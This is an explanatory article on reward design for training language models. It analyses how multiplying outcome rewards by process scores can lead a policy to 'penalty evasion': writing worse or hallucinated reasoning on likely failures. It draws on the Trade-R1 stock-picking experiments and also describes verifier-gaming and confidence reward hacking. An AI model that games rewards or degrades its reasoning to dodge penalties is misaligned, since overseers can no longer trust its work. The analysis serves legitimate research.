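# Multiplying outcome rewards by process scores: how negative outcomes reverse the incentive for quality

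## Outcome rewards, process scores and the three ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mostly to improve mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. In the simplest arrangement, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the answer was correct or the program passed its tests. Many developers also want the work behind the result to be sound, so they add a second score for the work and need a formula to combine the two into one reward. Multiplying them is a natural choice, but if the score for the result is negative, a higher score for the work lowers the reward.

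The example here is a stock-picking model based on the one that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained in *Trade-R1*. Every day the model reads financial news and market data, writes down its reasons and chooses a portfolio. The result is the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the return of a market index.

### From scores to a changed model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt and the text written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy. In the stock example, a rollout contains both the reasons and the portfolio. Because sampling is random, the same day's news can produce different rollouts.

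Training repeats a short cycle. The policy produces some rollouts, a reward function gives each one a number, and the algorithm compares that number with a baseline. The difference is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better the rollout scored than its comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field, include the update rule of REINFORCE, the algorithm on which the later ones build. For a prompt x and a rollout y with reward R and baseline b, the parameters of the model move in the direction

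(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term is the direction that makes the rollout y more probable. The factor R − b, called the advantage, sets the size of the step, and its sign determines whether y becomes more or less likely.

The rule does not account for why a rollout scored well. If a portfolio earned a lot by luck, the rule makes both the portfolio and the careless reasoning that preceded it more probable.

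Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for training models to reason, takes its baseline from the policy's own output. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and computes

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

Suppose the stock-picking policy writes three rollouts for one day's news, and the portfolios beat the index by 1, 2 and 6 percentage points. With those returns as rewards, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √((4 + 1 + 9)/3), or about 2.16. The advantages are −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. Training makes the first two rollouts less likely even though their portfolios beat the index, because the advantage measures only how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group. If all three had earned the same return, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The full algorithm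 also limits how far one update can shift the probability of a token, and it usually penalizes drift from a reference model.

### Why the result alone falls short

An *outcome reward*, r, is a score for the result of an attempt. In the example, it is the excess return. For a mathematics problem, it indicates whether the final answer matches the known one. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) says such rewards are popular because they are reliable and require few resources, since a checker needs to look only at the final answer. They can also work well with little else. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model of early 2025, learned from a reward for accuracy plus a small one for format, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that training it required no model to score the individual steps.

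A good result can still come from bad work. Stock prices are noisy, so a portfolio can rise for reasons unrelated to the analysis behind it. Bad work can also succeed in mathematics, though lucky guesses ought to be rare there. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge model check the reasoning behind correct answers from three language models, and it found flaws in 20 to 40 per cent of them. They then trained a model on outcome rewards alone. Its accuracy climbed steadily, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed near 30 per cent. These flawed successes seemed to speed up learning early on, when the model could rarely produce a fully correct solution. Penalising them slowed early progress but raised eventual accuracy.

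Some of these successes seem to come from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted correct answers with unsound reasoning into six types. In one type, which they called Miracle Steps, a confused derivation jumps to the right expression with no justification. When they made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83 per cent of the Miracle Step problems, against 63 per cent for the other types. The same faults appeared in leading models of 2025, in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the team picked questions that a smaller model had only ever got right through unsound reasoning.

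The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking whether the model's answer changed. They also asked a second model whether the reasoning pointed to one answer without the question. Across 40 tasks, outcome-only training of a small model generally raised accuracy, but the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient in 17. The results were mixed, and both measures reliably improved where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that involve images. Outcome-only training produced more right answers, but the number supported by the accompanying reasoning did not increase.

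### Where process scores come from

A *process score*, written s, measures how well the model went about the attempt, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example about stocks, a score near 1 means that the model's reasons are based on facts in the day's news and that its portfolio follows from them.

Early process scores relied on human annotators to label each step, which is slow and expensive. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared models that grade a whole solution with models that grade each step, using both to choose among candidate solutions to mathematics problems. According to Liu and colleagues, the two kinds of model led to nearly the same rate of wrong final answers in the 2022 work (14.8 and 14.1 per cent), but step grading cut reasoning errors from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent. In the 2023 work, which used harder problems, step grading also chose correct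 answers more often (78.2 against 72.4 per cent).

A *process reward model* spreads that effort further by learning from labelled steps and then scoring new ones. The labels need not come from people. One common method samples many continuations from a given step and records how many reach the right answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a continuation can reach the right answer by an invalid path, so the label measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct.

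Developers can also use a general language model as a judge to do the grading. Sun and colleagues ask the judge three questions about each stock pick: whether the evidence supports the reasons, whether the decision follows from the reasons, and whether the decision agrees with the evidence. The average of the three answers is s. Mang and colleagues give their judge a marking scheme written for each problem. But Ding and colleagues found that many models flag too much when checking for errors, including trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

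The simplest process scores are rules that a program can check, such as whether the answer follows a required format or stays within a length limit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared each calculation in a solution with a reference solution and used the share of matching steps as the score.

Each of these numbers, including r, is a stand-in for what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. In one experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against an imperfect automatic checker. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The experiment was small, with 320 sampled answers per run, but all five runs showed the same pattern.

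Process scores have the same problem. A policy can collect points for steps that are correct but irrelevant, which Liu and colleagues describe as a known failure of step-level rewards. An experiment by Palandye and colleagues gives weak evidence of this. Their very small model reached 63.7 per cent accuracy on school mathematics when trained on the step score alone, and 53.8 per cent when trained on outcomes alone. But in a closer check of 45 questions, only 22 per cent of the solutions from step-score training were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent from outcome training, and the step-score solutions were much too long. A blend of nine parts process to one part outcome reached 61.1 per cent accuracy and had the highest share of well-formed solutions, 60 per cent. Forty-five questions are too few to settle much, but the pattern suggests why designers would want both scores in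 the reward.

### Three formulas

Most designs use one of three forms, or a close relative:

- the *additive reward*, r + λs, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses;
- the *product reward*, r × s;
- the *gated reward*, which counts s only if the outcome passes a test.

The table gives their values for three stock picks, with r in percentage points, λ = 2, and a gate that opens when the portfolio beats the index.

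| Reward | Gain of 3, careful reasons (s = 0.9) | Gain of 3, careless reasons (s = 0.2) | No gain, careful reasons (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: r + 2s | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Product: r × s | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gated: r + 2s if r > 0, otherwise r | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0 |

With the additive reward r + 2s, a rise of 0.1 in s adds 0.2 whatever the market did, and Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for trying it. The DeepSeek-R1 reward is also additive, with a weight of 0.1 on the format score. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also use addition, taking a weighted average of a correct-answer reward and a step-accuracy score.

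Multiplying the outcome reward r by the process score s makes the value of good work depend on success. The derivative of r × s with respect to s is r, so careful reasons add a lot to the reward when the gain is large and nothing when it is zero. The designer also has no weight λ to tune. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) use the product to keep answers short. Their score is 1/(1 + α × length/average length), where the average is taken over the group and α sets the strictness. With α = 1, an answer of average length keeps half of its reward and one of twice that length keeps a third. They chose the product because a policy can earn an added bonus for brevity by writing less, whether or not it solves the task.

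A gate withholds the reward for presentable work when an attempt fails. In *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write programs, the score for reasoning counts only when the program works. This also helps under GRPO when every program in a group works, because the outcome rewards are then equal and all the advantages would be zero without differences in the reasoning scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends a gate to fix a summed reward that kept rising while accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues tried a strict version of the reverse, which gives the outcome reward only if a checker has verified every step.

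Researchers have not settled on one of these. Liu and colleagues list weighted mixtures, gated designs, and a method that leaves the reward unchanged and uses process scores to choose which rollouts to train on. They also leave open whether reinforcement learning needs process scores at all, since outcome rewards have worked well for some models.

Designs also differ in the values that r can take, which the formulas do not specify. Pan and colleagues define the standard checkable reward as a positive constant for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives 1 as the usual value for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one, and Ding and colleagues use +1 and −1. Li and colleagues assume a reward between 0 and 1 in their analysis of the product. The excess return of a stock portfolio has no fixed scale. It can be half a point or twenty, and it is negative when the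 portfolio does worse than the index.

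## Why multiplication rewards poor work when the outcome is negative

When an outcome reward r is multiplied by a process score s, better work raises the total reward if r is positive and lowers it if r is negative. In Li and colleagues' length control, r cannot fall below zero, so a higher s never lowers the reward. But a portfolio's excess return can be negative, and a higher s then lowers the reward.

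Suppose the portfolio trails the index by 4 per cent, so that r = −0.04. The reward is −0.036 if the reasoning is careful (s = 0.9) and −0.008 if it is careless (s = 0.2), so the worse reasoning raises the reward by 0.028. At s = 0 the penalty for trailing the index disappears. If the portfolio had beaten the index by 4 per cent, the same drop in s from 0.9 to 0.2 would have lowered the reward by 0.028, from 0.036 to 0.008.

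Sun and colleagues measured this effect in their stock-picking model and call it *penalty evasion*. The policy shrinks the penalty for a negative outcome by lowering the process score.

### The order of the four cases

The problem is easiest to see when a right answer has r = +1 and a wrong one r = −1. Let good work have s = 0.9 and poor work s = 0.2. The product then gives this ranking:

1. right answer, good work: +0.9
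2. right answer, poor work: +0.2
3. wrong answer, poor work: −0.2
4. wrong answer, good work: −0.9

Under multiplication, a model that reasons soundly about a hard question but gets it wrong receives the lowest reward of all. People can disagree about whether a careful wrong answer should rank above a lucky right one, but it is hard to justify ranking it below a careless wrong one, at least if s really measures quality.

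Multiplying the outcome reward by the process score s scales the reward's distance from zero. A low s brings the reward closer to zero, which lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one, so poor work reduces the penalty for a failed outcome.

Low process scores also weaken the incentive to get the answer right. The reward is r × s, so the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is proportional to s. It is 1.8 when s = 0.9, 0.4 when s = 0.2, and zero when s = 0. A policy that has learned to write poor reasons for hard questions therefore gains little from answering them correctly.

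The same algebra appears in robotics. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on the Moon and reach for targets with an arm. Their training method enforces safety limits by multiplying the reward at each step by 1 − δ, where δ runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the robot breaks a limit. The factor 1 − δ is a kind of process score for safe movement. Designers usually also subtract a penalty for wasted power, and the factor shrinks that penalty along with the rest of the reward. At δ = 0.25, the maximum the team set for minor limits, a power penalty of 0.4 becomes 0.3. When the robot breaks a hard limit, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears.

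Fast, forceful movements make this worse because they use more power and also break the joint limits, which shrinks the penalty just when it is needed. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that the formula creates an incentive to break limits, and they avoided it by making every term of the reward non-negative. However, the factor also shrinks the task reward, so breaking a limit raises the total for that step only if the penalties exceed the task reward. Otherwise, the violation still lowers the total, though by less than the designer intended.

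### When poor work pays

Penalty evasion requires an outcome reward that is sometimes negative. If a wrong answer has r = 0, the quality of the work on a failed attempt doesn't affect the reward. Multiplying more scores together does no harm by itself. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful reasoning steps by a separate factor for each of four kinds of low-value step, and by another for length. The penalty factors and the score for useful steps are all positive, so improving any one of them can never lower the reward.

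The policy must also be able to change s without changing r very much. This is easy in the stock example because the return depends only on the portfolio, so the model can choose the same shares and give different reasons for them. Sun and colleagues argue that training on returns alone already separates the shares from the reasons, as the policy memorises past winners and stops relying on the news. However, rewriting the reasons has a limited effect on their process score, because one of its three parts ignores the reasons and compares the portfolio directly with the evidence. If that part stays at 0.9 while the other two fall to zero, s is still 0.3.

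In most tasks, careless work also makes the outcome worse, but the outcome may have to get much worse before carelessness lowers the reward. The careful portfolio that trails the index by 4 per cent gets −0.036. A careless one with s = 0.2 gets the same reward only when it trails by 18 per cent. If it trails by more than 4 but less than 18 per cent, it gets a higher reward than the careful portfolio despite a worse return and worse reasoning.

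### Failure must be partly foreseeable

The model writes its reasons before anyone knows the ten-day return, so it cannot lower s in response to a loss. It can only learn to write poor reasons in situations where losses are likely. Let p be the probability of success, and let the outcome be +1 or −1. If s does not affect the outcome, the expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × (−s) = (2p − 1) × s

and its slope in s is 2p − 1. At p = 0.4 the slope is −0.2, and lowering s from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the expected reward from −0.18 to −0.04. At p = 0.6 the slope is +0.2, and the same change lowers the expected reward from 0.18 to 0.04. At p = 0.5 the quality of the work makes no difference on average.

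The policy does not have to calculate any of this. Of ten rollouts for a prompt with p = 0.4, about four succeed and six fail. Successful rollouts get more reward when their process scores are high, while failed rollouts get more reward when their scores are low. These two effects oppose each other, and there are more failures than successes.

The formula can favour careless work even when carelessness makes a right answer less likely. Suppose that careful work (s = 0.9) has a 40 per cent chance of producing a right answer and careless work (s = 0.2) has only a 10 per cent chance. The expected rewards are −0.18 for careful work and −0.16 for careless work, so the policy earns more by working carelessly, even though it loses three quarters of its correct answers. Careful work would earn more only if careless work succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

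Work on confidence offers a more general way to see this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study models that give an answer and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one g(c), so the expected reward is

p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

The paper looks for functions f and g under which the model does best by stating c = p, its true chance of being right. Replacing c with s and setting f(s) = s and g(s) = −s gives the product reward, which fails that test because its expected value is linear in s. The best s is 1 when p is above a half and 0 when p is below it, so nothing in the reward makes the model stop at slightly careless work. Other parts of training, such as the penalty for drifting from a reference model, may keep quality from falling further.

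Tan and colleagues also require the best achievable expected reward to rise with p, so that a model always gains by improving its chance of success. When the outcome reward is multiplied by the process score, that best value is 2p − 1 if p is above one half and 0 otherwise. If a model can already write an answer with s = 0, it therefore gains nothing by raising its chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent.

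An answer with s = 0 earns zero reward, just as a refusal to answer would. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) studies a reward with an explicit option to abstain, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the designer requires. Answering then has a positive expected reward exactly when the chance of success exceeds t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer earns −1, so the product with outcomes of ±1 gives the policy the same choice between risking an answer and settling for 0. The difference matters to users because they can see an abstention, whereas a policy that avoids the penalty through s = 0 still gives them an answer, supported by bad reasons.

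When outcomes vary in size, the mean outcome replaces 2p − 1. A portfolio with a 60 per cent chance of trailing the index by 2 points and a 40 per cent chance of beating it by 5 has a mean excess return of +0.8 points. It will probably trail the index, but good reasons still raise its expected reward because the mean is positive.

Everything so far assumes that the policy can treat likely failures differently from likely successes. Suppose a policy faces two kinds of prompt equally often, one with p = 0.8 and the other with p = 0.2. If it cannot tell them apart, it must do work of the same quality on both. The average slope is then zero, so no choice of s beats any other. If it can tell them apart, it does best with good work on the easy prompts and poor work on the hard ones. With s limited to 0.9 and 0.2, this yields an average reward of 0.21, against 0 for any uniform policy. The average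 process score is then 0.55, which does not show that the quality of the work depends on the difficulty of the prompt.

A policy with no information about the outcome responds to an average incentive. The product pushes s up every day if the policy's portfolios beat the index on average, and down every day if they trail it, regardless of how a particular day turns out. Either way, the policy isn't lowering s specifically on the days it loses. Sun and colleagues describe a return as r = r* + ξ, where r* is the part that sound reasoning can justify and ξ is random noise with a mean of zero. The noise drops out of the expected slope, which leaves r*. Markets are hard to predict, so the incentive on any given day may be small, however large the eventual loss. In mathematics, the prompt often reveals how hard the problem is, so a policy should be better able to predict the outcome.

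### The choice of zero

The *zero point* is the outcome that the designer treats as neutral. With an outcome reward alone, its position is a matter of convenience. Adding a constant c to every r leaves the ranking of the rollouts as it was, and under GRPO it leaves every advantage unchanged too, because the mean rises by the same c. With the product it matters a great deal:

(r + c) × s = r × s + c × s

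The constant has become a bonus for the process score, with weight c. If c is negative, it is a charge on good work.

Stock returns show how easily this can happen. If a portfolio rises by 1 per cent while the index rises by 3, its raw return is +1 and its excess return is −2. Every rollout for that day is compared with the same index, so the two measures rank the portfolios identically. But when the return is multiplied by the process score s, careful reasoning raises the reward under the raw return and lowers it under the excess return. Sun and colleagues also subtract 0.3 percentage points for trading costs, so a portfolio that exactly matches the index counts as a small loss. Subtracting trading costs is sensible when measuring an investment, but it turns some positive returns negative, and better reasoning then lowers the reward for those portfolios.

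The same thing happens with right and wrong answers. The table shows three ways to assign numbers to them. If r is the whole reward, all three are equivalent under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale.

| r for right / wrong | Right, s = 0.9 | Right, s = 0.2 | Wrong, s = 0.9 | Wrong, s = 0.2 | Expected slope in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | p |
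| 1 / −1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 2p − 1 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.2 | p − 1 |

When the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, good work never lowers the final reward. With rewards of 0 and −1, good work lowers the final reward when the answer is wrong and has no effect when it is right, so even a policy that is right nine times in ten has an incentive to work badly. With the usual rewards of 1 and −1, the incentive depends on how difficult the prompt is.

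Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this kind of change on purpose in *ConfClip*. Their s is the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its own answer. They began with rewards of 1 and 0, but all wrong answers then scored the same, so they changed the 0 to −1. A wrong answer now earned −s, which penalized the most confident errors most heavily. They also expected the change to encourage exploration on hard problems, where a hesitant wrong answer would lose less than a confident one. The change made training unstable until they restricted the range of s.

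Multiplying every r by the same positive number has no such effect, because each reward keeps its sign. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* relies on this when it shrinks the very large penalties that arise as t approaches 1. It multiplies the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions by one positive factor, so answering still becomes worthwhile when the chance of success reaches t. For the same reason, scaling down all the outcome rewards will not stop a model from evading penalties.

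### Two negatives make a positive

A process score that can itself be negative adds another failure. Suppose that s runs from −1 for very bad work to +1 for very good work. A wrong answer with somewhat poor work then receives

−1 × −0.5 = +0.5

which is exactly what a right answer with somewhat good work receives. A right answer with poor work gets −0.5, as does a wrong answer with good work. The best case and the worst case are tied at the top. If the work is as bad as possible, a wrong answer earns +1, the highest reward available.

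Allowing negative process scores creates a worse problem than penalty evasion. When s cannot fall below zero, a policy that expects to fail can at most escape the penalty, so its expected reward never rises above zero. When s can be negative, the same policy can earn a positive expected reward. The expected reward is still (2p − 1) × s, which becomes 1 − 2p at s = −1. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of success can therefore expect 0.8, as much as one with a 90 per cent chance and perfect work. Lowering p further increases this reward, so a policy that can get a question wrong more reliably by trying to has an incentive to do so.

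Some schemes for training confidence create a similar incentive. In what Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking, the model learns to give wrong answers because their accuracy is easier to predict. This can happen when the whole reward is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is the model's stated confidence that its answer is right, a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². A right answer with a confidence of 1 and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 both earn the maximum score of 0, but it is usually much easier to produce an answer that is certain to be wrong. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness removes the incentive.

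A designer can accidentally introduce negative process scores, for instance by subtracting the average score to centre the data. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 prevents a negative outcome and a negative process score from multiplying into a positive reward. It does not prevent penalty evasion, because a lower process score still shrinks the penalty when the outcome is negative.

### What the product assumes about preferences

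In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out *multi-attribute utility theory*, which studies how to combine several things of value into one number. It starts from a person's preferences and works out which formulas can represent them. An attribute is anything the person cares about, such as the salary or the holiday in a job offer. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if preferences among gambles over the first do not depend on the fixed level of the second. If someone prefers a guaranteed 15 days of holiday to an even chance of 10 or 20, whatever the salary, holiday may be utility independent of salary.

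For an outcome r and a process score s, utility independence of s means that the utility has the form

U(r, s) = a(r) + b(r) × u(s), with b(r) > 0 for every r

The outcome r can change how much the process score s matters, but it must not reverse which scores are preferred. The product reward has the form a(r) + b(r)u(s), with a(r) = 0, b(r) = r and u(s) = s, and it meets this condition only when r is positive. When r is zero, s has no effect on the reward, and when r is negative, a higher s lowers the reward. The product therefore fails even a weaker requirement, which covers only values of s known for certain and not gambles over them. Under that requirement, the order of preference among those values should be the same for every r.

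Keeney and Raiffa do use products. When each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, their theory gives

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two attributes, each scaled from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and k₁ and k₂ are weights. If both weights are zero, only the product u₁u₂ remains. This product has the same form as r × s, but its slope in u₂ is u₁, which is never negative because its scale starts at the worst outcome. Giving a wrong answer −1 puts zero in the middle of the scale, so the slope of r × s in s is negative for wrong answers. A utility normally has no natural zero, and adding a constant to it changes no decision, but multiplying two utilities requires a particular zero for each.

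The theory allows preferences to reverse, and sometimes a designer wants this. In ConfClip, Zhang and colleagues want high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, so the sign of r should decide whether high or low confidence is better. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) multiply outcomes of ±1 by a factor that grows with the novelty of a rollout. They measure novelty by how far the rollout would push the model's parameters in a different direction from the other rollouts, giving the successful ones the most weight. More novel right answers get more reward because they may contain a different way to solve the problem. More novel wrong answers get a larger penalty because Liang and colleagues regard a wrong answer that resembles the successful ones as a near miss and want to discourage it less.

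In both designs, s describes something that is desirable only in a successful attempt. Sound reasoning is desirable in a failed attempt too. A person who reads the reasons before buying the shares has the best chance of spotting a bad choice if those reasons are accurate, so the quality of the work may matter most when the outcome is negative and multiplication rewards poor work.

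## Experiments in which models learned to shrink a penalty

The most direct evidence of penalty evasion comes from Trade-R1, the stock-picking system that Sun and colleagues described in January 2026. When they trained it on r × s, its process scores were lower on losing picks than on profitable ones. The algebra predicts this pattern, but it could also have other causes.

### The stock-picking experiment

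The policy was Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. For every trading day, the team collected about 30,000 tokens of news, market data and interview transcripts, and paired them with each of 15 investment styles, such as buying companies with reliable dividends or struggling companies with new managers. For each of the 15 resulting prompts, the model gave its reasons and picked a handful of stocks, which the team weighted by market value.

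The outcome reward r measured returns against the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The process score s combined three consistency scores from a judge, the language model Doubao-seed-1.8. A retrieval program gave the judge only the passages about the chosen stocks, which cut its input to about 10,000 tokens. GRPO compared eight rollouts for each prompt.

The model trained on Chinese A-shares (shares listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen) and news from July 2024 to June 2025. The test covered July to October 2025 in both the Chinese market and the US market, whose stocks were not in the training data.

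The main comparison was between the return r alone, the additive reward r + 2s, and a sign-dependent reward equal to r × (0.5 + s) after a gain and r × (2 − s) after a loss. A higher s raises the sign-dependent reward in both cases. *Alpha-R1* (2025), a system for choosing trading signals that also starts from Qwen3-8B, similarly makes its penalty for poor reasoning proportional to the absolute value of the return, so the penalty still lowers the reward when the return is negative.

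| Training reward | Return in China (%) | Process score in China | Return in US (%) | Process score in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.6 ± 2.6 | 0.897 | 16.9 ± 4.0 | 0.774 |
| r | 37.6 ± 1.8 | 0.437 | 12.6 ± 1.2 | 0.659 |
| r + 2s | 39.4 ± 1.2 | 0.956 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 0.758 |
| Sign-dependent | 37.8 ± 1.7 | 0.974 | 15.3 ± 4.3 | 0.777 |

The returns are four-month totals, with standard deviations. Over the same period, the CSI 300 rose 17.9 per cent and the US S&P 500 rose 10.4 per cent.

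In China, training on returns alone lowered the process score from 0.897 to 0.437 and raised the rate of hallucinations (made-up claims in the reasons) from 1.9 to 22.5 per cent. Both rewards that included s kept the process score above 0.95 without reducing returns. These large differences are good evidence that rewarding returns alone damages the reasoning.

These results may partly reflect the model learning what this judge scores highly, because the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the test. Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a preset step, before the model had converged, and they leave open whether it would have learned to exploit the judge's errors in a longer run.

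The variation between training runs is also unclear for the process scores. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times and report averages. They give a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.015 for the sign-dependent model's hallucination rate in China, but five non-negative numbers with a mean that low cannot vary that much. The standard deviation probably describes variation among individual answers, in which case it does not measure how much the training runs differed.

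### Returns in the US

Sun and colleagues argue that the sign-dependent reward generalises better because it earned 15.3 per cent in the US, against 12.6 for returns alone and 11.4 for the additive reward. These gaps of 2.7 and 3.9 points are both smaller than the sign-dependent model's standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the standard deviations for returns describe the five runs, the gaps are about 1.4 and 1.7 times their standard errors, so chance could easily have produced them.

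The untrained model's results are a more serious problem for this claim. It earned 16.9 per cent in the US, more than any of the trained versions. Its process score was almost the same as the sign-dependent model's (0.774 against 0.777), and its hallucination rate was lower (6.9 against 8.0 per cent). Three larger models that the team tested without training them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, earned between 18.4 and 21.3 per cent. At most, then, the sign-dependent reward harmed performance on US stocks less than the other two rewards did. I don't think this is evidence that a skill transferred between markets.

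The material given to the judge affected Chinese returns more than the choice among the three rewards did. When the judge received the whole day's material instead of only the selected passages, the sign-dependent model's return fell from 37.8 to 26.5 per cent and its process score from 0.974 to 0.807. Returns under the three rewards differed by less than 2 percentage points.

### Process scores on gains and losses

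Sun and colleagues tested the plain product in a separate comparison with the sign-dependent reward. They split the results by whether the pick made a profit or a loss.

| Training reward | Process score, profits | Process score, losses | Hallucination rate, profits | Hallucination rate, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r × s | 0.711 | 0.578 | 10.4% | 17.6% |
| Sign-dependent | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

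They conclude that the model trained on r × s had learned penalty evasion. The hallucination rates also support this conclusion. However, the chart that shows these numbers has no error bars and doesn't give the number of picks in each group, and there may have been few losing picks. If the chart covers the same Chinese test as the main results, about nine in ten of the sign-dependent model's picks must have been profitable, because its overall score of 0.974 is so close to its score on profitable picks.

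Neither the model nor the judge sees the return, so a gap in process scores between profits and losses means that the scores partly predicted how the shares would move. Penalty evasion would produce such a gap if the model could tell which picks were likely to lose and wrote worse reasons for them. But the gap could also arise without evasion. Careless analysis may have led to worse picks, or confusing news on some days may have made it harder both to reason well and to pick well.

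The gap between the average scores implies that picks with good reasons made a profit more often than picks with poor ones. Suppose the model wrote only good reasons (s = 0.9) and poor ones (s = 0.2). To match the reported averages, 73 per cent of the profitable picks and 54 per cent of the losing ones must have had good reasons. If half of all picks lost money, a pick with good reasons made a profit 57 per cent of the time and one with poor reasons only 37 per cent. If one in ten lost money, the figures are 92 and 84 per cent. The first difference would be remarkable for a ten-day bet on shares, and even the second is substantial. Any explanation has difficulty with a difference of either size, because evasion requires the model to have foreseen losses that well, and the alternative requires careful reasoning to have improved the picks by that much.

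The sign-dependent model does little to help choose between the explanations, because its scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that they leave little room for a gap, whatever the cause. The model trained on returns alone would be a better control. Its reward ignored s, so writing badly could not reduce a penalty, and its process scores varied widely from answer to answer. If its scores were also lower on losing picks, multiplication would not be needed to explain the gap. Sun and colleagues do not report separate scores for winning and losing picks for this model or the untrained one.

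They also did not measure whether the model could foresee losses, which it would have to do to evade the penalty. The investment style named in the prompt is one plausible source of foresight. A style that avoids fast-growing companies can trail an index for months in a rising market, so the model could have learned that some styles usually lose. If it did, process scores should have dropped mostly for the styles that did badly during training. Breaking the scores down by style would be a simple way to test this.

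### Low scores on profitable picks too

Penalty evasion also does not explain the larger difference, which is between the two trained models on profitable picks. The model trained on r × s scored 0.711 on these picks, and the sign-dependent model scored 0.975. This gap of 0.264 is about twice the 0.133 gap between profitable and losing picks under r × s. The score of 0.711 is also well below the untrained model's overall score of 0.897, even though poor reasons reduce the reward when a pick makes money.

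A weak average incentive would explain this. Under the product, the incentive to raise the process score s depends on the average return, where gains and losses cancel. Under the sign-dependent reward, it depends on the average size of the return, so losses add to the incentive. If a policy gains 5 points on half of its picks and loses 4 on the other half, its average return is 0.5, but the average size is 4.5. Training on returns alone lowered the process score to 0.437, and the product's incentive may have been too weak to stop that decline. The product's scores of 0.711 and 0.578 are both higher, which suggests that multiplying by s still protected the reasoning somewhat compared with ignoring it.

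If the model could not foresee losses at all, negative values of r × s would have only this effect, and quality would be lower on every pick. The designer would still have a good reason to avoid r × s, but the model would not have learned to work badly when it expects to fail.

The ablation also changed the range of the multiplier, not just the direction of the incentive after a loss. The product multiplies every return by a number between 0 and 1, while the sign-dependent reward multiplies gains by 0.5 to 1.5 and losses by 1 to 2. When s = 0, the product removes the return from the reward, but the sign-dependent reward keeps half of a gain and doubles a loss. A cleaner comparison would keep the multiplier between 0 and 1 in both versions and reverse only the effect of s on losses.

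A team could test for evasion on math problems, which don't have the noise of market data. It would measure how often a model solves each problem, then train one copy on r × s with wrong answers worth 0 and another with wrong answers worth −1. If the model learns evasion, process scores should fall in the second copy but not the first, and mainly on problems the model usually fails. ConfClip made this switch from 0 to −1, but its s measured confidence, which should fall anyway when failure is likely.

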